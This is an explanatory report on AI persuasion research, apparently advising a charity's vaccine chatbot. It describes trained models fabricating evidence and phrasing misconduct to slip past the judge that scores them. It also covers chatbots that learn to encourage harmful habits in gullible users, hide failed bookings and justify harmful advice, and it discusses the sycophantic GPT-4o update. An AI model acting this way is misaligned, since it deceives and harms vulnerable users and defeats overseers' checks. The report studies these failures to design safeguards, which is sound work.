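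In the case of the sailor's bag, a 4B prosecutor model trained with guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalties won by arguing from the listed evidence, without inventing a confession. The juror's belief in guilt was 0.35 after the first speech and 0.82 after the second, which was enough to convict.

The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because of how they were designed. Suppose an honest speech would move the juror from 0.1 to 0.5, for a reward of 0.4, and an invented confession would move the juror to 0.9. After a penalty of 0.3, the fabrication still earns 0.5, more than the honest speech. If the honest speech could move the juror to 0.7, it would earn 0.6, more than the fabrication. A fixed penalty is therefore least likely to deter fabrication when the honest arguments are weak. The judge's label also records only whether a strategy appeared, so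 further fabrications in the same speech add no penalty. The charity could instead penalise each false claim, or refuse to send any message that contains one.

The last remedy added training in recognising fabrications to the training on belief shift. The models learned from real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and fabricated claims. They became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications but used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. Penalties reduced those strategies but did not much improve the models' ability to recognise fabrications. A model that passes a test of spotting false claims may therefore still make them when doing so increases its reward.

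### One model as juror and judge

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and acted as the judge that labelled the strategies. This overlap is less of a concern for counting fabrications, because the judge has the list of evidence and the juror does not. The results also followed a similar pattern when Wei and colleagues replaced the juror with a model from another company, DeepSeek.

The larger concern is that the same judge set the penalties and measured how well they worked. A model trained this way can score better either by avoiding misaligned strategies or by phrasing them in ways the judge does not detect, and the judge's count cannot distinguish between the two.

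Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the judge's labels for 30 games. The students agreed with 95 per cent of them, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 (1 would be perfect). This is reassuring, and some of the games came from models trained with penalties, though after 100 training steps rather than 200. But the students saw the judge's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement, and none of the games came from the models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most. The charity should use a different judge for its final check than for training, and have people read conversations from the version it plans to release without seeing any labels first.

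### Sales pitches, campaign statements and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on tasks closer to a sponsor's work than courtroom persuasion is. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. In each case they had instructions to stay faithful to the source.

For each item, a model wrote two versions and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. Many of these people were based on short sketches of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used two models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

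The abstract pairs gains with harms, such as a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. But the paper's results show that some of these pairs combine figures from different models or training methods. In the table below, wins are the share of contests in which the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50 per cent would be a tie. Harm is the share of messages that an automated judge flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or for adding figures not in the source (in the other tasks).

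| Task and model | Trained on | Wins | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

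In sales, the abstract's gain comes from the first row and its 14 per cent rise in deception from the second. The method that produced the gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. In elections, the 4.9 per cent gain comes from Llama, but the rises of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populist language come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 per cent. Pairing each gain with the rises from the same method or model weakens the sales result but makes less difference in elections, where Llama's rate of added figures rose by 26 per cent.

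The social media results in the abstract do belong together, and they show the largest harm. The share of posts with added figures rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent for Qwen, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test posts. The same training lowered the rate for Llama. In sales, the 14 per cent rise in misleading pitches amounts to about three more out of 1,024, too few to support a strong conclusion.

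The label "disinformation" is also imprecise, because the judge looked only for numbers that were not in the source. It would flag a true figure from the model's memory and miss a false claim without a number. In one example, the article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80. This error is worth catching, but it is much less serious than an invented confession.

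El and Zou repeated the experiments with a simulated audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, instead of by life stories. Populist language and misrepresentation again increased on average, but added figures in election statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The training had similar benefits with both audiences, but its side effects depended partly on how the researchers described the audience.

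In a test of whether the gain in sales carried over to humans, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained model's in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, close to the 55.9 per cent in simulation. Only 38 people made these choices, and the significance test treats every choice as independent, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 suggests. The human test also did not examine whether misleading claims caused the preference.

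When El and Zou tried to train a commercial model through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task on safety grounds but allowed the sales and social media tasks. A sponsor outside politics can't assume that its supplier will stop this kind of training.

### Experiments with 76,977 people

The best evidence on human listeners comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain rated their opinion on a political issue from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to take a particular side. The participants then rated their opinion again, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The results below are from the preprint. The version published in *Science*, *The levers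 of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), reports the same numbers of participants, models and issues.

Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model did. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

A second language model, with access to web search, checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. It rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages, all from one version of GPT-4o. Because the researchers assigned people to models and methods at random, they could measure what each change did to both persuasion and accuracy:

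| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model selects each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

In the first row, a reward model trained on earlier conversations predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion most, and the system sent that one. Selecting replies this way raised persuasion and lowered accuracy without any change to the model that wrote them. The figures are for open models, which anyone can download and modify. The average gain in persuasion was smaller with commercial models, at 0.63 points.

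The second row covers supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations as examples. The resulting models were more accurate but no more persuasive, so training on successful conversations does not always make a model less truthful.

The third row compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are similar in size. OpenAI's changes between the two versions affected persuasion and accuracy more than the reward model did. A charity that rents a model from a supplier could see the same kind of change after an update, even if it does no training itself, so it should repeat its accuracy checks whenever the supplier releases a new version.

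Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors its arguments to each individual. They gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some experiments also details such as age, education and party. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point. This finding is about what to say to people, so it does not contradict the evidence that choosing whom to contact by uplift can matter a great deal. But it gives the charity little reason to collect sensitive information for its chatbot to use in arguments.

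Finally, the researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive options, using a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.1 factual claims each instead of 5.6, and 29.7 per cent of those claims were inaccurate instead of 16.0 per cent. That works out at roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. The increase happens to be close to the one in Wei and colleagues' courtroom, but an inaccurate claim in a political discussion may be an honest error, whereas any item not on the courtroom's list of evidence must have been added.

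### Why the juror and the public responded differently

In the human experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested directly whether false claims persuade. They told one model, Llama3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, and found it no more persuasive than the same model told to rely on facts and evidence. Across all the experiments, after controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that a larger number of inaccurate claims was associated with more persuasion. They suggest that inaccuracy may be a by-product of getting models to make more claims. Models persuaded people better when they made more claims, but many of the changes that increased the number of claims also made them less reliable.

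The instruction to fabricate was a weak test, however, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. In these experiments, each additional claim of any kind was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If half a claim added 0.15 points, the experiment could not have detected the effect. The result makes a large benefit from telling this model to fabricate unlikely, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive a model that lied freely could be.

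The juror's instructions probably account for much of the remaining difference. Wei and colleagues told their juror that all the evidence was true, which made fabrication as effective as possible. Suppose that a written confession would turn up in half of all trials where the defendant is guilty, and in one in 200 where he is innocent. A juror who starts at a 0.1 probability of guilt and accepts the confession as real should move to 0.92. The juror should move only to 0.18 if he thinks there is an even chance that the prosecutor is dishonest and would produce such a confession in half of all trials, whether or not the defendant is guilty. People talking to a chatbot about politics have not been assured that what it says is true. They can also draw on what they already know, and El and Zou note that real users may penalise invented information for this reason.

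The subject matter differs too. A single document can settle who stole a bag, but someone's view on immigration or tax is unlikely to depend on one statistic. Flu vaccination is somewhere in between. A false report of deaths at the local hospital could decide the matter for some people, but a slightly wrong figure for last year's cases probably would not.

The fixed list of evidence may also have led the prosecutor to invent facts when it needed more information. The prosecutor has three long speeches to fill and a limited number of facts. When the juror asks for more, the prosecutor can repeat itself or invent something. A chatbot discussing public policy has far more true material to draw on, though its claims may become less accurate as it makes more of them. If this is right, the number of claims could explain much of the effect in both settings, and Wei and colleagues' correlations can't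 rule that out.

The human experiments may understate the danger because a model told to fabricate has had no practice at finding which fabrications work, whereas the prosecutors had 100 steps of feedback. A similar amount of training against real people might teach a model more convincing lies than a prompt can produce. A good test would have the trained prosecutors argue to human jurors, tell only some of the jurors that the evidence might be false, and hold the number of claims constant.

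The answer affects how much persuasiveness the charity would lose by removing false claims from the chatbot's messages. If the claims are mostly a by-product, it can remove them and keep nearly all of the persuasive effect. If people are persuaded by the false claims themselves, removing them will make the chatbot less effective, as the penalties did in the courtroom. The charity has to remove them in either case, since it has already ruled out false claims about flu or the vaccine.

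The charity can give the chatbot a list of approved facts, as in the courtroom, so that staff and automated judges can more easily identify any claim not on it. If the charity trains the chatbot on a simulated audience, it should tell that audience that some claims may be false. Before release, it could block every claim not on the list and compare the trained chatbot with the untrained one in conversations with real people. If the trained version no longer does better, the charity has no reason to use it.

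## Learning from live users: singling out the susceptible and changing what people want

The charity's chatbot could keep learning after its release. Visitors would give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a developer would retrain the chatbot on these ratings every week. The ratings would be free and come from real people instead of a simulated audience. But continued learning from users can introduce two faults. The system can learn which people reward bad behaviour and behave badly only with them, and it can learn to change people to make them easier to please.

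### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
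|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge towards something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or theft | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, through a booking tool that always fails | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | Play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
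| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the good examples and less like the bad ones, ran new conversations with it, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

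Before training, the chatbot rarely did anything harmful outside the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one published transcript, the trained chatbot praises a pharmacist's plan to take medicine from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed similarly.

### When only 2 per cent of users are susceptible

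In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, because many people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement in a habit they want to quit. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to encouragement of the habit, and others, who did not. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

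Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Some invented ratings show why this pays:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
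| Encourages only the susceptible | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only a tenth of a point, which staff would probably take for a small improvement. But in a conversation with a susceptible user, the difference is five points, which is large enough for training to pick up.

The chatbot could learn to target gameable users even without notes about gullibility. In a further test, half of the users were gameable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. In another test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind it was talking to. It behaved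 harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Hiding visitors' personal details from the charity's chatbot would therefore give only limited protection, as it would with an uplift model.

The same thing could happen with a vaccine chatbot. Most visitors might give a thumbs up for clear facts, and a few frightened ones for being told it is fine to wait. The chatbot would learn to reassure the frightened visitors, who would then stay unvaccinated, and its average rating would rise.

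The researchers chose the 2 per cent figure and did not estimate how many real people would reward harmful advice. Their instructions to the simulated users determined which ones would. They admit that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The experiments show what a chatbot can learn if some users reward harmful advice, but the researchers did not test this on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems.

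### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples of safe and unsafe replies into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell very little. But the chatbots scored better on standard safety tests, so the remedy made the problem harder to see. The tests were already poor at finding it. On measures of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as before training.

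The researchers also had an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was best in every setting. Filtering often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations it mainly changed the chatbot's tactics. Instead of lying about the booking, the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed this, although its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's error messages and that hiding an error was deception.

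In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. A filter can therefore fail even when its individual decisions look reasonable. Penalties and good demonstrations worked better in the courtroom experiments, but those experiments did not test whether a model singles out susceptible people.

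Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have given a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasons before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one comparison, an exhausted restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a small amount to get through the week. The chatbot told him to take it when he was described in the notes as dependent on its guidance, and advised against it when he was described as open to other ways of managing stress.

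### Approval from real users

Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of live users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of a chatbot, trained with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and 28 per cent at 0.3. But both versions scored worse on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further at 0.3. Users often give a heart as they close a conversation, and when optimised too heavily for hearts, the chatbot began to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

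Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, including those in which users bond with the chatbot. A small and unusual group can therefore have a large influence on training, and so can people with bad intentions. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), ordinary users can use a small amount of malicious feedback to spread false information through a model's answers.

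Two studies with human participants suggest that people's approval is a weak safeguard. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

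These results support the claim that ratings can rise while users are worse off. The evidence that a chatbot will find and exploit a small minority of users is weaker, and still comes mainly from simulation. Meta's figures are averages over all users, so they can't show whether the chatbot treated some of them worse. Sabour and colleagues' advisers were given their objective rather than learning it from ratings.

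### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

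The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test included the same kind of rating that the update had been trained on, so it was not an independent check, and neither was the judge in the courtroom experiments. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release, and to blocking a release over problems such as deception even when A/B tests look good.

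The case shows that a product can pass a full set of checks and still have a fault that becomes clear within days of release. It does not prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because the company changed several things at once and this is its own early account.

### Clicks over ten rounds

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later distrust. But a system optimised for long-term satisfaction can also increase it by changing what users want.

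Suppose the charity runs a news feed that shows a reader one post per round. A neutral post gets a click with probability 0.5 in every round. A provocative post gets a click with probability 0.3 in the first round, when the reader finds it off-putting, and 0.8 in each later round, because seeing the first one has made the reader want more.

A learner that looks one round ahead picks the neutral post, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. Over ten rounds, the expected numbers of clicks are

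neutral: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

provocative: 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5.

A learner that counts clicks over all ten rounds therefore picks provocation, which is already ahead by 1.1 to 1.0 after two rounds. It can do this without a concept of manipulation, because it only has to learn that showing a provocative post now leads to more clicks later.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this for a simple model in which a person can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, and it looks far enough ahead, it will always do best by causing the switch.

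Looking only one round ahead is also unsafe. A reader who has already acquired the taste elsewhere clicks on provocation with probability 0.8, so a short-sighted learner would also choose provocation for that reader. Short-sighted systems also favour clickbait, which gets clicks today but loses readers' trust over time. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored systems that look further ahead. They conclude that changing how far a system looks ahead cannot remove every incentive to influence people.

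### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

A developer who tries to keep a system short-sighted may also fail. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change the data they will later receive, for instance by changing their users. They call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though it were not there, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough training.

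In one of their tests, a learner plays a repeated game against its own past choices, cooperating or defecting in each round. Defecting adds half a point to the current round but takes a full point off the next. A learner meant to maximise only its current score should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. Cooperating would mean it had begun to give up points now to gain more later, as the news feed does when it gives up a likely click in the first round.

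Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner was still trained only on the current round. This happened because the replacement step favoured learners whose earlier choices had raised their later scores.

The charity could create the same kind of selection by accident. Its chatbot might learn from one reply at a time, while staff run several versions and, at the end of each month, keep the one that got the most clicks. This favours a version that changed its visitors early in the month and got more clicks from them afterwards.

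One possible remedy is context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of each learner's changes goes to another learner. In the charity's case, this would mean rotating visitors between versions. Context swapping removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests, but did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. In that simulation, population-based training made the system more accurate but also changed users' interests, and the mix of users, further and faster. Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic, so the simulation can't show how strong the effect is among real readers.

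A click rate can rise without anyone's interests changing if readers who don't click leave. Suppose 40 of 100 readers click and 50 of the others leave. If the same 40 click in the next round, the rate rises from 40 to 80 per cent. To avoid mistaking this for success, the charity should divide clicks by the number of readers it started with, including those who have left.

### Whose preferences count

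It is not obvious whether the provocative posts in the ten-round example served the reader. If we treat the click probabilities as a rough measure of how much the reader wants each kind of post, the answer depends on which preferences we use to judge the ten rounds:

| Preferences used | Neutral posts | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's at the start | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The reader's in each round | 5.0 | 7.5 |
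| The reader's at the end | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The numbers alone may not be enough to decide what the system should do. The posts themselves produced the later preferences, which may seem an obvious reason to go by the first row. But if the feed had offered language lessons, dull at first and enjoyable once the reader had learned a little, the numbers could be exactly the same, and most people would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own example, in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They note that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

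They compare eight possible standards and find a serious objection to each:

| Standard | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| Initial preferences | Seems to remove any gain from changing people | Can lock in early views, including unhealthy ones |
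| Preferences they would have developed without the system | Allows for natural change | Gives up on helping people to improve on that, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Preferences at each moment, but with no influence on how they develop | Prevents influence altogether | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| The next step only | The system can't plan to change people | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
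| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Works if the choice is good | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Act only if no set of preferences would judge the result worse than inaction | Leaves nobody worse off by any of their own standards | May permit only inaction |

Optimising for a person's initial preferences can even lead a system to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he was.

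A persuasion campaign cannot avoid the choice by forbidding all influence, because its purpose is to change what people think. Besides ruling out manipulation, the charity could ask visitors beforehand what kind of help they want and, some weeks later, whether they are glad they had the conversation. Requiring both answers to be favourable is a rough version of the last standard in the table. The later answer alone is not enough, because a manipulated person may be satisfied with the result.

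### Estimating the change before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, to infer their preferences and how these changed over time. They then simulated the same users with the new recommender.

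To decide which changes to flag, the team compared the predicted preferences with two reference points. One was the users' initial preferences. The other was how their preferences would develop if they saw random content, as an approximation of having no recommender. The researchers then trained a system to choose items that users would like by both of these standards as well as by their current preferences. In a test with simulated users, the scores were:

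| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term system had the most engagement, but its users ended up with content they would not originally have wanted. Training on all three standards largely fixed this. It lowered engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the ordinary long-term system, but by only about 8 per cent compared with the short-sighted one.

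These scores came from the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company can't observe. When the team used its own predictions instead, the ordinary long-term system scored 1.28 by initial preferences, compared with a true score of −0.08. The predictions still ranked the long-term systems in the right order, so they may be more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how much harm one does. The researchers also designed the simulated users, who are simpler than real people, so that a long-term system would gain from changing them, and assumed that the team knew how users' preferences lead to choices.

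A small charity probably has too little data for this method. It could instead keep its chatbot fixed and use the ratings only to choose conversations for staff to read. The chatbot would no longer improve automatically, but it would also stop learning from visitors it could exploit or change. Staff should read highly rated conversations as well as poorly rated ones, because the susceptible users in the therapy experiments gave their highest ratings to harmful advice.

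## Measuring the effect on people

The charity needs to compare against its holdout group to find out how many extra vaccinations the campaign caused. It also has to look for harms, which are often harder to detect than benefits.

### Fixing the outcome and the harms in advance

Before sending anything, the charity should write down which outcome it will count and when, for example flu vaccinations in the health service's records by 31 January. The plan should also state the smallest rise that would justify the cost, the harms staff will look for, the largest harm they would accept and the groups they will examine separately. Researchers often publish a dated plan like this, a practice called preregistration, so that outsiders can check that nobody chose the outcome after seeing the results.

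Fixing the date of the test in advance prevents the common mistake of testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result. If a letter has no effect, a single test at the 5 per cent level will give a false positive one time in 20. If staff test after each of five equal batches of data and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14 per cent. The charity may still want to check for harm every week, because a false alarm about harm usually causes only a delay.

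### Leaving people out at random

The charity should draw its holdout group from the people it would otherwise contact. If its model picks 25,000 wavering people, a computer should choose some of them at random to get no letter, advert or invitation to the chatbot until the count is over. One letter can influence everyone in a house, so assigning whole households is safer than assigning individuals.

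After that, everyone stays in the group the computer put them in. People who open health letters differ from people who bin them, so comparing only the readers with the holdout group would bring back the bias that random assignment removes. An **intention-to-treat** comparison includes everyone assigned to be contacted and everyone assigned not to be. If one person in five reads the letter, and reading it raises the chance of vaccination by 5 percentage points, the measured effect is 1 percentage point. This is the right figure for deciding whether to repeat the campaign, since the charity pays for the unread letters too.

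### How many people the test needs

A standard rule for two groups (arms) of equal size is

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²,

where n is the number of people in each arm, p is the rate without a letter and δ is the change the charity wants to detect. The rule gives an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level if the true change is δ. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A result has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, the extra 0.84 makes this happen 80 per cent of the time, and the 2 is there because chance affects both arms.

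| What the charity wants to detect | Rate without a letter | Change (points) | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on the whole list | 40% | +1 | 38,400 |
| Benefit to the wavering | 40% | +6 | 1,070 |
| Harm to the distrustful | 30% | −3 | 3,730 |

A test needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. If only one person in five reads the letter, the effect shrinks to a fifth, so the test needs 25 times as many people.

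The charity can't afford 38,400 letters, but it can compensate with a larger holdout group. If it sent its 25,000 letters to people chosen at random and held out the other 75,000, it would have just under an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point effect. If it wrote only to people who were wavering, a holdout group of about 530 would be enough, because the group it wrote to would be so much larger. Holding those people out would mean about 32 fewer vaccinations.

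### Measuring what people do

Vaccination records cover people who would never answer a survey. The charity still needs surveys for some of its guardrail measures, such as trust in vaccines, but it should not substitute a change of opinion for a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both in large experiments and found sizeable effects on behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites those experiments as showing that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Those experiments also found that conversations packed with information, which do well at changing attitudes, did less well at getting people to act. A charity that chose its chatbot's script by the change in opinion could therefore pick one that brings fewer people to the clinic.

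Hackenburg and colleagues' study, first released in June 2026, compared AI with skilled human persuaders on both kinds of outcome. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. They were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group talked with an AI model about a non-political topic.

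| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
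| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters' row compares them with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows pool all three.

AI's lead seems to come from how fast it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). AI might therefore lead by less, or not at all, in spoken conversation, which the study did not test.

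The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This was real money, but people had only just received it, and giving it away in seconds took less effort than going to a clinic to get vaccinated.

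Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Asking the charity's chatbot users about honesty at the end of a chat would therefore be nearly useless as a guardrail measure for accuracy.

### Measuring again later

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, found that nearly all experiments measured persuasion immediately after exposure. The few follow-ups differ on how much of the effect lasts. An immigration experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that about 57 per cent of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments found that roughly 40 per cent remained after a month.

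In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their expert comparison. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

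How much the fading matters depends on the goal. An effect on flu vaccination needs to last only until the person gets to a clinic, but a campaign meant to create a yearly habit needs an effect that lasts for years.

Sponsors rarely want to wait years for a result. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a way to combine several short-term outcomes into a prediction of a long-term one, which they call a **surrogate index**. The charity could use it to predict next winter's vaccinations:

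1. In older records, it estimates how next winter's vaccination depends on this winter's behaviour, such as vaccination, bookings and visits to the website, and on characteristics such as age. In symbols, it estimates h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], where Y is the long-term outcome, S the short-term outcomes and X the characteristics.
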